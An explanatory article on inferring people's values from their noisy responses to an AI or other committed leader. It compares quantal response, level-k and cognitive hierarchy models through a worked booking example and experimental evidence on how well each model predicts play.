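# Inferring a person's values from their responses to an AI when people only noisily best-respond

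## What does it mean to infer a person's values from their responses to an AI?

Inferring a person's values from their behaviour means using their choices to work out how much different outcomes are worth to them. Economists have long studied this under the name of revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket at one set of prices and a different basket at another reveals a little about their tastes each time. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, is usually used to predict how people will act when their values are known. Inverse game theory starts from the actions and works back to values that could have produced them.

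In one form of the problem, an AI system commits to a rule, such as a price, a patrol schedule or a policy for granting requests, and then records how people respond. The system's operator uses the responses to infer what people value, either to set a better rule next time or to learn what they want. This inference always needs a model of how people choose. The traditional model is that people always choose what is best for them. Because real people sometimes choose otherwise, the inferred values can be wrong.

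### Where the problem arises

For example, from 2023 until December 2025 the delivery company Instacart offered retailers a service that showed shoppers different prices for the same product, in the same store at the same time, to learn what customers would pay. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported the end of the service, which followed an investigation by three advocacy and consumer groups. In that investigation, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers filled identical baskets at the same time, and the 193 usable records showed more than one price for 74% of the items. A dozen eggs at one Washington store had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said that it assigned the prices at random, and the investigators found no statistically meaningful link between price and a shopper's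 age, income, gender or race. The company's chief executive had told investors in 2024 that its pricing algorithms help to work out which categories customers are "more price sensitive on". This is an inference about the values of shoppers in general rather than those of one person.

Ride-share and delivery platforms set pay as well as prices. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, to document how they set prices and, where it applies, workers' pay. The order opens a study and makes no finding of wrongdoing. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports the agency's statement that offers to drivers may follow opaque formulas, possibly including a driver's record of accepting earlier offers. If a platform did set pay this way, each acceptance or refusal would be evidence about the lowest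 pay the driver will take. A driver who understood that would have a reason to turn down offers worth taking. The simplest models treat each response as a choice about the present offer alone.

Security patrols are the oddest of these settings because the person whose values matter is an adversary. *PROTECT*, a 2012 paper, describes the system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. The system treats the Coast Guard as moving first and a would-be attacker as responding. Its designers replaced the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker with quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. They believed this was the first real deployment of that model. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, point out that a defender would also like to learn the attacker's incentives, and can infer them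 from how the attacker responds to different defences.

### Leaders, followers and best responses

Egg prices, driver pay and harbour patrols share a structure that economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader cannot back out and that the follower learns of the commitment before moving. He illustrates this with a game in which each player has two actions. A payoff matrix lists both players' payoffs for every combination of actions, with the leader's first in each cell.

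| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both sides move at once. Up gives the leader a higher payoff than Down whatever the follower does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2), so the leader plays Up. The follower's best response (the action with the highest expected value given the other side's strategy) is then Left, and both get 1. Neither side can gain by changing its action alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard game theory prediction for simultaneous play.

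If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response becomes Right, and the leader gets 2. Just announcing Down would not achieve this, because the follower would know that the leader would want to switch back to Up at the last moment.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over actions. If it plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower compares the expected values of Left and Right, which are their payoffs averaged using those probabilities. Left is worth 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49, and Right is worth 0.51. The follower therefore plays Right, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not which action was drawn. A follower who saw each draw would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, so the leader's expected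 payoff could not exceed 2.

An AI system is an unusually clear example of a leader because its software commits it to a strategy. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, give the example of an autonomous car that meets a pedestrian who wants to cross. A given version of the software fixes the probability that the car stops rather than proceeds. The pedestrian doesn't know this probability and can only estimate it from how often the car stopped before. So people may depart from the best response because they choose noisily even when they know the leader's strategy, or because they are wrong about the strategy.

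### Running the game backwards

In Conitzer's matrix, the follower gets 1 when the leader plays Down and the follower plays Right. Suppose we don't know that payoff and call it *w*. If the leader plays Down with probability *q*, the follower's expected payoff is 1 − *q* from Left and *qw* from Right. A best-responding follower switches from Left to Right where the two are equal, at *q* = 1/(1 + *w*), so we can infer *w* from the switching point. A switch at *q* = 1/2 means *w* is 1, and a switch at *q* = 1/4 means *w* is 3.

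Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, does this with data from people playing repeated laboratory games. Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from how often the players chose each action, and compared the estimate with the payoff the experimenters had set. Only experiments allow this check, because in data from a working market nobody but the players knows the true values, so a badly wrong estimate can go unnoticed.

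Wu and colleagues credit the concept of inverse game theory to Kuleshov and Schrijvers, whose paper *Inverse Game Theory* (2016) asked which utilities could motivate the equilibrium behaviour an observer sees. The paper showed that a computer can find such utilities efficiently in most commonly studied games if the observer knows the game's structure. Inferring the structure as well is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) reduces the unknowns to a few weights, each measuring how much a player cares about a known feature of the outcome, and looks for weights that make the observed actions consistent with an equilibrium.

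The single-person counterpart in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function, a numerical score that behaviour maximises, from optimal behaviour. For example, one might watch a driver choose routes and infer how many minutes a toll is worth to them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between inferring a reward to imitate someone and inferring it to learn their preferences. If a machine only has to imitate the driver, it matters little whether the inferred reward is the real one, so long as the imitation works. Learning what the driver prefers is harder because it requires the real reward.

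The same ambiguity arises in both fields. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that values of zero for every outcome fit any behaviour, and that multiplying every value by the same positive number changes no best response. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value under the assumed model, and the scale of a person's values is not identifiable from best responses alone. Kuleshov and Schrijvers resolve this by requiring the values to add up to 1. Including a sum of money among the options is a more natural solution. The money serves as an anchor payoff, a known quantity against which to measure the unknown ones.

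Misspecification is a separate problem that arises when an analyst infers values with a model of choice that differs from how the person chooses. For example, the analyst might assume that a shopper compares every price when the shopper sometimes grabs the nearest carton. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2022), in *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, observe that predictions from inferred preferences are guaranteed to be accurate only if the assumed model is correct. Collecting more data does not help, because the analyst interprets each new choice with the same wrong model. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They conclude that some misspecification will nearly always remain, and ask how large it can be before the inferred values become unreliable.

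A leader has one advantage over an onlooker because it chooses the situations in which it observes the person. Suppose eggs always cost $3.99 and a shopper always buys them. An onlooker learns only that the eggs are worth at least $3.99 to this shopper. A seller who controls the price can try $4.59 and then $4.69. If a perfectly consistent shopper buys at the first price and refuses at the second, the eggs are worth between $4.59 and $4.69 to them. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, turn this idea into a procedure. After each response, the leader updates its estimate of the follower's unknown costs, then picks the action it expects to be most informative about them. The most informative offer may lose the sale, so a second version weighs what the leader would learn against what it would give up.

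### The booking example

The booking example, an invented case, reduces the problem to a single unknown number. An AI booking service controls early appointment slots. It commits to granting each request for one with probability *x*, and it shows the person *x*. The person can either request a slot, which is worth *v* dollars to them if the service grants it and 0 if it refuses, or take a sure 4-dollar credit. Requesting therefore has an expected value of *xv* dollars. The person returns many times and treats each visit separately. The service knows *x*, the size of the credit and how often the person makes a request, but not *v*. Because the credit is the anchor payoff, the estimate of *v* is in dollars.

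The truth, hidden from the service, is *v* = 10. A person who always best-responded would request the slot whenever *x* was above 0.4 and take the credit whenever it was below. This person is noisier, and follows a quantal response rule:

log-odds of requesting = λ(*xv* − 4)

The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. The factor λ is the person's precision, which sets how sharply their choices react to differences in value. The true λ here is 0.5. The rule gives the following behaviour.

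| Probability of granting, *x* | Expected value of requesting | Best response | How often the person requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $3 | Credit | 38% |
| 0.4 | $4 | Either | 50% |
| 0.5 | $5 | Request | 62% |
| 0.8 | $8 | Request | 88% |

At *x* = 0.5, a request is worth a dollar more than the credit, but the person still takes the credit on 38 of every 100 visits.

The service can estimate *v* from such a record using likelihood, the probability that a model with a given candidate value assigns to the observed data. Suppose the service sets *x* at 0.5, sees 62 requests in 100 visits, and has the right rule and the right precision. The rule predicts a request rate of 50% if *v* is 8 and 73% if *v* is 12. The record is about 18 times as probable under *v* = 10 as under either of those values. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the candidate that makes the data most probable. Here, the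 log-odds of 62 against 38 are 0.49, so 0.5 × (0.5*v* − 4) = 0.49, and *v* comes to $9.96. The estimate is four cents below the true $10 because the record rounds the true request rate of 62.2% to 62 in 100.

That success depended on knowing how the person chooses, which a request rate alone does not reveal. If the service assumed a precision of 1 instead of 0.5, it would infer a value of about 9 dollars from the same 62 requests. It might instead assume that the person best-responds exactly, or reasons only a few steps about the other side, as in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. What *v* would it infer from the same request rates under each model, and how far would that be from 10?

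## What do the rival models say a person will do?

A model of behaviour takes the payoffs of a game, plus one or more parameters, and gives the probability that a person will choose each action. The main models differ in how accurately they assume people predict what the other side will do and how reliably people then pick the best action.

### Best response and quantal response

In the booking example, a person who always best-responds requests the $10 slot on every visit at *x* = 0.5 and never at *x* = 0.3. Their request rate is 100% whether a request is worth one cent or four dollars more than the credit.

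Quantal response drops this all-or-nothing feature. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, describe its central idea as "cost-proportional errors", meaning that people make a mistake more often when it costs them less. The usual version is the logit formula:

probability of action *a* = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*))

*U*(*a*) is the expected value of action *a*, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. The true λ is 0.5. At *x* = 0.5, a request is worth $5, so its term is exp(2.5), or 12.2. The term for the credit is exp(2), or 7.4. The request rate is therefore 12.2/(12.2 + 7.4), or 62%. This matches the earlier figure because, with only two actions, the formula reduces to the log-odds rule used in the booking example.

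A person with λ = 0 chooses each option half the time, whatever the payoffs are. As λ grows, the formula approaches best response, and a λ of 5 already gives a request rate of 99% at *x* = 0.5. The size of λ depends on the unit of value, so a λ of 0.5 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.005 with payoffs in cents.

Multiplying the value of both options by ten changes the probabilities, although adding a dollar to both does not. If the slot were worth $100 and the credit $40, the person in the example would request 99% of the time at *x* = 0.5 instead of 62%. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this dependence on scale awkward, because standard utility theory treats two sets of utilities as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other. The formula makes sense if people choose more carefully when the stakes are higher.

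### Where the logit formula comes from

One derivation goes back to psychologists' experiments on perception. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give the example of a subject who must say which of two lights is brighter. Subjects rarely err when the difference is large, but they do little better than chance when it is tiny. We can model this by supposing that the subject perceives each brightness with a random error and reports whichever light seems brighter.

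The same idea applies to values. Suppose the person perceives the value of requesting as *xv* + με₁ and the value of the credit as 4 + με₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random disturbances and μ sets their size in dollars. They request if the first total is higher, which happens when ε₂ is less than ε₁ + *d*, where *d* = (*xv* − 4)/μ.

Now let each disturbance follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a draw below *t* is exp(−e^(−*t*)). If ε₁ equals *t*, the person requests with probability exp(−e^(−(*t* + *d*))). To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of *t*, weighting each by its density, e^(−*t*) exp(−e^(−*t*)). Substituting *u* = e^(−*t*) turns the average into a simple integral:

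∫₀^∞ exp(−*u*(1 + e^(−*d*))) d*u* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

This is the logit formula with λ = 1/μ. The person in the booking example has a μ of $2, so a one-dollar advantage is small compared with the noise.

What the disturbances represent matters for inferring values. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that they could be errors in working out expected payoffs, or real influences on the person's payoffs that the model leaves out. If they are errors, someone who takes the credit at *x* = 0.5 has lost a dollar in expected value. If they are real influences, the person may not have needed an early appointment that morning, and taking the credit was the right decision. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which it is from request rates alone.

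The shape of the disturbances also matters. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which an unrestricted model predicts that a person will usually pick the worse option. One option is worth 1 and the other 2, and only the worse option has a disturbance, which is +2 with 90% probability and −18 otherwise. The disturbance averages zero, but the worse option seems to be worth 3 90% of the time, so the person picks it that often. Haile and colleagues prove that disturbances chosen in this way can reproduce any pattern of play in any finite game where each action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the disturbances to a player's actions must be independent, or must share one distribution, as long as the analyst doesn't require both. Most applications require both, and most use the Gumbel distribution.

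Goeree and colleagues respond by placing conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff must make it more likely, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. In the booking example, the last condition means the person requests more often than not whenever *x* is above 0.4, but it doesn't determine how much more often.

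Even the direction of the Gumbel distribution's skew can matter when there are three options. With two, it makes no difference, because the gap between two reversed Gumbel draws has the same distribution as the gap between two ordinary ones. If one option is better than two equal rivals by μ, the ordinary version predicts that people will choose it 58% of the time, and the reversed version predicts 62%. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) compared the two versions on standard datasets from several applied fields and found that the reversed version performed better.

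A different derivation treats careful choice as costly mental work. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, describe a person who starts from a default set of probabilities, *d*(*a*), and pays a cost for moving away from it. The person picks new probabilities, *f*(*a*), to maximise

Σ *f*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − (1/λ) Σ *f*(*a*) ln(*f*(*a*)/*d*(*a*))

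The first sum is the expected value. The second is the relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the default. If the default in the booking example is a coin toss and *p* is the probability of requesting, setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *xv* − 4 = (1/λ) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the logit rule again.

At *x* = 0.5, always requesting would earn 50 cents more per visit than tossing a coin, but the mental effort would be equivalent to losing $1.39. Requesting 62% of the time gives the largest net gain, because it earns 12 cents more than tossing a coin and takes effort equivalent to losing 6 cents.

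This derivation also allows for an uneven default. If the person's habit is to request only 20% of the time, the log-odds fall by 1.39 at every *x*, and the request rate at *x* = 0.5 drops from 62% to 29%, even though the slot is still worth $10 to them.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In the booking example only the person is noisy, because the service has fixed *x* in advance. When both sides choose at the same time and both are noisy, each has to allow for the other's mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of choice probabilities in which every player quantally responds to the actual probabilities of the others. The paper proves that one always exists. With logit responses, QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

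In a small matching game, for example, Player 1 chooses Up or Down while Player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 wins if the result is Up and Left or Down and Right, and Player 2 wins otherwise. A win is worth 20 points, except that Player 1 gets 80 for Up and Left. The game belongs to a family that Friedman and Ward used in an experiment, varying the prize for Up and Left (*Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, 2019).

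In the Nash equilibrium, each player randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent between their two moves. Player 2 plays Left 20% of the time, which makes Up and Down each worth 16 points on average to Player 1. Player 1 plays Up 50% of the time. Strangely, raising Player 1's prize from 20 to 80 therefore changes only Player 2's behaviour.

For the QRE, take a precision of 0.05 per point, and let *p* be the probability of Up and *q* the probability of Left:

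log-odds of Up = 0.05 × (80*q* − 20(1 − *q*)) = 5*q* − 1

log-odds of Left = 0.05 × (20(1 − *p*) − 20*p*) = 1 − 2*p*

Both equations hold when *p* is 0.72 and *q* is 0.39. Player 1 now favours the action with the large prize. Player 2 expects this and leans towards Right. In *Stochastic Equilibria* (2022), Friedman describes this "own payoff effect" as a well-known regularity in experiments and one of the main reasons for QRE's success.

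### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

QRE assumes that people know how others will behave, mistakes included. Level-k models assume instead that people predict others' behavior in a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 play, and so on.

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) tested this kind of reasoning with groups of 15 to 18 people. Each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and picks 22, and the next two levels pick 15 and 10. Level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0, the only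 Nash equilibrium, as *k* rises.

In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, nobody chose 0, and almost half the guesses were near 33 or 22. A level-2 player who guesses 22 mistakenly expects everyone else to guess 33, but chooses correctly given that belief.

Applied work usually adds some noise to this model. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's version, players at levels 1 and 2 each have a fixed probability of choosing something other than their best response. Unlike in quantal response, this probability doesn't depend on how much the mistake lowers the player's payoff. Players also ignore the errors of lower-level players.

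An analyst who can freely choose the mix of levels may be able to fit almost any data, much as with unrestricted disturbances. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives a two-action game in which level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B. If 37% of people choose A, the analyst can say that 37% are level 1. A fixed formula for the distribution of levels prevents this. With the most common formula, the Poisson distribution, the model can only predict that between 50% and 62.5% of people choose A.

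Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, build the Poisson distribution into their model. The proportion of people who do *k* steps of thinking is

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ)τ^*k*/*k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. They argue that each extra step puts more strain on working memory, so the ratio of *f*(*k*) to *f*(*k* − 1) should fall as *k* rises. If it falls in proportion to 1/*k*, the distribution is Poisson. With their suggested τ of 1.5, 22% of people are level 0, 33% are level 1, 25% are level 2, 13% are level 3 and the rest are higher.

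The model also makes a different assumption about what people believe. A level-*k* player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their correct relative proportions, but wrongly believes that nobody else thinks as hard as they do. When τ is 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of others are level 0 and 60% are level 1. In the guessing game, they expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so they guess 27 rather than 22. Guesses at higher levels settle in the low twenties instead of approaching 0, and the predicted group average is about 33. Camerer and colleagues report that experimental averages are typically between 20 and 35.

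They also point out that more thinking makes people's beliefs more accurate in this model, because higher-level players take account of more of the population. In the level-k model, more thinking can make beliefs less accurate. For example, a level-6 player believes that everyone else is level 5, when almost nobody is.

### Combining noise with limited reasoning

*Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) had already combined the two ideas. In the form that Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, level-0 players choose at random, while level-1 and level-2 players respond quantally, with precisions that can differ. Level-2 players know that level-1 players are noisy but may be wrong about how noisy, so the model has a third precision for the one they believe level-1 players have. The three precisions and the two free proportions of the levels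 make five parameters.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy needs only two, τ and λ. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, define it by replacing best response with quantal response in the cognitive hierarchy model:

behaviour at level *m* = quantal response, with precision λ, to the Poisson-weighted mixture of levels 0 to *m* − 1

The table below gives each model's prediction for the matching game, with λ = 0.05 and τ = 1.5 wherever a model uses them.

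| Model | Player 1 plays Up | Player 2 plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 72% | 39% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 74% | 45% |

A level-1 Player 1 expects Left half the time, which makes Up worth 40 points on average and Down worth 10. A level-2 Player 2 expects Up and so plays Right. A level-3 Player 1 expects Right and switches to Down. In the cognitive hierarchy model, no Player 1 above level 0 switches to Down, because enough level-0 and level-1 opponents still play Left to make Up the better choice.

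QRE and quantal cognitive hierarchy give nearly the same figure for Player 1, though they describe different thought processes. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, show that the ideas behind them are closely related. They start with a version of QRE in which people differ in precision, then suppose that each person can imagine others only up to some limit of precision. This becomes the cognitive hierarchy model if everyone responds perfectly to their beliefs, except for a type that chooses at random.

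### What people do without thinking about the other side

All the hierarchy models depend on how they describe level 0, because each higher level is a response to it. They usually assume that level-0 players choose at random, but Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that this is often implausible. Few people would choose, or expect others to choose, an action that always gives everyone a very low payoff.

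They distinguish strategic behaviour, which responds to explicit beliefs about what others will do, from all other behaviour. Non-strategic people may still consider payoffs carefully. They might choose the action with the best possible outcome, the one with the best worst case, or the one that limits how much they could regret it. They might also look for the fairest outcome or the largest total payoff. In symmetric games, where the players are in identical positions, they might pick the action that would give the highest payoff if everyone chose it.

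One way to combine these rules is to give each a weight. An action's score is a small constant for noise plus the weights of all the rules that recommend it, and its probability is its share of the total score. In the booking example, the best-case rule recommends the request, which is worth $10 if granted, and the worst-case rule recommends the credit, which is worth at least $4, while a request could yield nothing. Suppose the best-case rule has a weight of 0.3, the worst-case rule has a weight of 0.5, and the noise constant is 0.2. Requesting then scores 0.5 and the credit scores 0.7, so the person requests 42% of the time. This percentage is the same for every *x* between 0 and 1, because neither rule uses the probability of success.

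### Choice error and belief error

Nash equilibrium requires people to have correct beliefs about one another's strategies and to best-respond to them. QRE keeps the correct beliefs but allows people to choose noisily (choice error). Level-k and cognitive hierarchy keep the best responses, except at level 0, but allow people's beliefs about the other side's strategy to be wrong (belief error). Quantal cognitive hierarchy allows both kinds of error.

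Belief errors can also arise without counting steps. Friedman proposes a noisy belief equilibrium, in which people best-respond to beliefs that vary at random around the truth. Such beliefs might come from a small sample of past behaviour. Suppose the booking service doesn't display *x*, and on each visit the person sees the outcomes of four randomly chosen past requests. They treat the proportion granted as the true probability and best-respond to it. Since they need a probability above 0.4, they request if the service granted at least two of the four.

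| True *x* | Chooses noisily, knows *x* | Best-responds to a sample of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 97% |

Someone who relies on a sample and never makes a choice error can therefore look very much like someone who makes only choice errors. One way to tell them apart is to change the stakes. If the slot and the credit were both worth ten times as much, the person who chooses noisily would request 99% of the time at *x* = 0.5, but the one who relies on a sample would still request 69% of the time. Friedman shows that, in general, multiplying payoffs by a positive constant has no effect in noisy belief equilibrium. Logit QRE, by contrast, tends to predict more sensitivity to the stakes than experiments find.

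A more direct method is to ask people what they believe. Friedman and Ward had subjects state their beliefs about their opponents five times for each game, without feedback. A subject's answers for the same game typically spanned 23 percentage points. This variation helped predict what subjects did, so it wasn't just careless reporting. When the researchers modelled beliefs and actions together and removed one source of noise at a time, they found that noise in beliefs was as important as noise in actions. Beliefs were also biased on average, contrary to both QRE and noisy belief equilibrium.

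### When levels of reasoning matter

Levels of reasoning describe how people form beliefs about the other side. If the booking service displays *x* and the person believes it, they don't need to reason about what the service will do. Everyone at level 1 or above therefore compares 10*x* with 4 and responds to *x* in the same way. Level-0 people toss a coin instead. In a population with τ = 1.5, they make up 22% of people and lower the request rate at *x* = 0.5 from 100% to 89%.

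Now suppose the service keeps *x* hidden. A level-1 person imagines a level-0 service that grants or refuses at random, and so assumes that *x* is 0.5.

| What the person does | *x* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees *x* and best-responds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sees *x* and responds quantally | 38% | 62% | 88% |
| Assumes *x* = 0.5 and best-responds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Assumes *x* = 0.5 and responds quantally | 62% | 62% | 62% |

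If the service cuts *x* from 0.5 to 0.3, the level-1 person behaves as before. At *x* = 0.5, a quantal responder who sees the probability behaves the same as one who assumes it is 0.5, so the service can distinguish them only by changing *x*. A level-2 person would need some belief about what the service prefers. If they thought it preferred to refuse requests, they would expect a refusal and take the credit every time.

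If people doubt a displayed probability, it doesn't determine their best response by itself. Someone who thinks the true chance is half the advertised one would best-respond by requesting only when the service advertises a chance above 0.8.

Limited reasoning can also affect whether anyone commits. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, study two firms that each decide how much to produce and, without knowing the other's plans, whether to commit early. For realistic values of τ, the model rules out the standard Stackelberg outcome. A firm that commits first may produce more than it would in simultaneous play but less than a Stackelberg leader would.

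## Which model best predicts how people play?

Experimenters choose the payoffs in their games, so they can test a model of behaviour by using it to predict from the payoffs how often people will choose each action. They then compare the predictions with what people did. In the largest tests of this kind, models that combine noisy choice with limited reasoning usually predict best, and Nash equilibrium predicts worst. The better models differ little in accuracy, even though they explain the same choices in different ways.

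### Ten data sets and 142 games

Wright and Leyton-Brown collected ten published data sets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They studied initial play, which is how people behave in a game that is new to them and gives them no feedback. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model's parameters to nine of them, and predicted the choices in the tenth. They did this for each part in turn, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different divisions.

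Testing on new games matters because a flexible model can fit noise in the data it was fitted to. One variant ranked fifth on the games it was fitted to but 14th at predicting the others.

The score is the likelihood of the choices in the held-out tenth, divided by what their likelihood would be if everyone chose at random.

| Model | Free parameters | Likelihood relative to random choice | The same, per choice |
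|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10^90 | 1.16 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10^108.7 | 1.20 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 10^110.5 | 1.20 |
| Highest-scoring variant | 7 | 10^113.5 | 1.21 |

The numbers in the third column are enormous because each is a product over about 1,400 choices. The last column gives the average factor for a single choice. Most of the games offered three actions, so random choice gives each a 33% probability. A factor of 1.20 means the model typically gave a 40% probability to the action a person chose. The figure for the cognitive hierarchy model is 39%.

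Even a perfect forecast can have a low score, because people make different choices in the same game. If 50% of people choose one action, 30% another and 20% the third, a model that predicts exactly those percentages scores only 36% on this measure.

Level-k predicted about as well as cognitive hierarchy in most data sets. QRE did worse than both on the pooled data but better than both in five individual data sets. Wright and Leyton-Brown took this as a sign that noisy choice and limited reasoning are separate phenomena, each worth including. On the pooled data, quantal level-k, which includes both, predicted better than all the models with only one.

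Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two data sets, even after the researchers added some probability of choosing at random. They added it because, in 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose, so the observed data would have been impossible under the unmodified model. Random choice received well over half the weight in the fitted model.

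Oddly, level-1 players in quantal level-k had a precision of 0.16 for each cent of payoff, but level-2 players believed that this precision was only 0.05. One explanation is that people underestimate each other. Another is that level-2 players expect to meet a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, which looks much like a population of very imprecise level-1 players. Quantal cognitive hierarchy assumes such a mixture and predicts slightly better with three fewer parameters, so Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend it.

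Their estimates also disagree with Camerer, Ho and Chong's suggestion that people take 1.5 steps of thinking on average. For the plain cognitive hierarchy model, these estimates put τ between 0.70 and 0.76, which implies that almost half of people are level 0. But level-0 players are the only source of noise in that model, so they have to account for everyone's mistakes. When the model includes quantal response, τ rises to 1.12 and the level-0 share falls to 33%. Researchers still use the older figure when they have no data to fit. *General Social Agents* (2025), for example, uses a τ of 1.5 to generate benchmark predictions for 1,500 new games.

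### Better descriptions of level 0

If a third of people are level 0, it matters how the model describes them. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) searched, both by hand and with software, for a better description of level-0 play than random choice. A weighted mixture of four of the rules described earlier worked well: best case, worst case, fairness, and the highest payoff if both players choose the same action. Fairness had the largest weight. Adding more rules of this kind improved the model's fit to old games but worsened its predictions for new ones.

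The four rules improved level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy improved the most, so the gap between the three models narrowed. This suggests that quantal response had partly been making up for a poor description of level 0.

A neural network can also learn level-0 behaviour from data, as in the earlier model GameNet. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) prove that the part of GameNet meant to describe level 0 can represent strategic reasoning. For instance, it can compute which action offers the other player their best possible outcome, then respond to that action. Such a level-0 model no longer separates people who think about their opponent from people who don't.

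Their alternative, ElementaryNet, first combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number, such as their sum or difference. This discards the information needed to work out what the other player will do and also respond to it. The researchers compared the networks on 366 games and 26,553 choices:

- Without any strategic reasoning on top, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters.
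- With one level of quantal response added, it predicted about as well as GameNet.
- With two or three levels, its predictions got substantially worse, perhaps because the larger models overfitted.

The first result is good evidence that people respond to their beliefs about each other, since even a very flexible model fails if it leaves this out. The second suggests that a model with just one step of such reasoning can predict play fairly well if it describes level 0 well.

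### Games that people play 200 times

People who play the same game many times can learn how others behave, so counting steps of reasoning becomes less useful for predicting play. In *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) compared five theories of where play settles, using 12 games with two actions per player. Their 2005 working paper describes groups of eight people, four in each role, who played anonymously against randomly chosen opponents over 200 periods. Researchers have since used these data to check inferred payoffs against the real ones.

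Two of the theories were Nash equilibrium and QRE. In a third, action-sampling equilibrium, people best-respond to a small sample of their opponents' past actions, like the person who judges the booking service by four past requests. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare small samples of what each action has earned them. In impulse balance equilibrium, people feel drawn towards whichever action would have earned them more last time, with extra weight on losses, and play settles where these impulses cancel out.

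The 2008 article ranked the two sampling theories and impulse balance above QRE, with Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment under the same title, found errors in the calculations. In their corrected analysis, Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and the other four do about equally well. In earlier experiments, they found that the other theories beat impulse balance once those theories also gave extra weight to losses.

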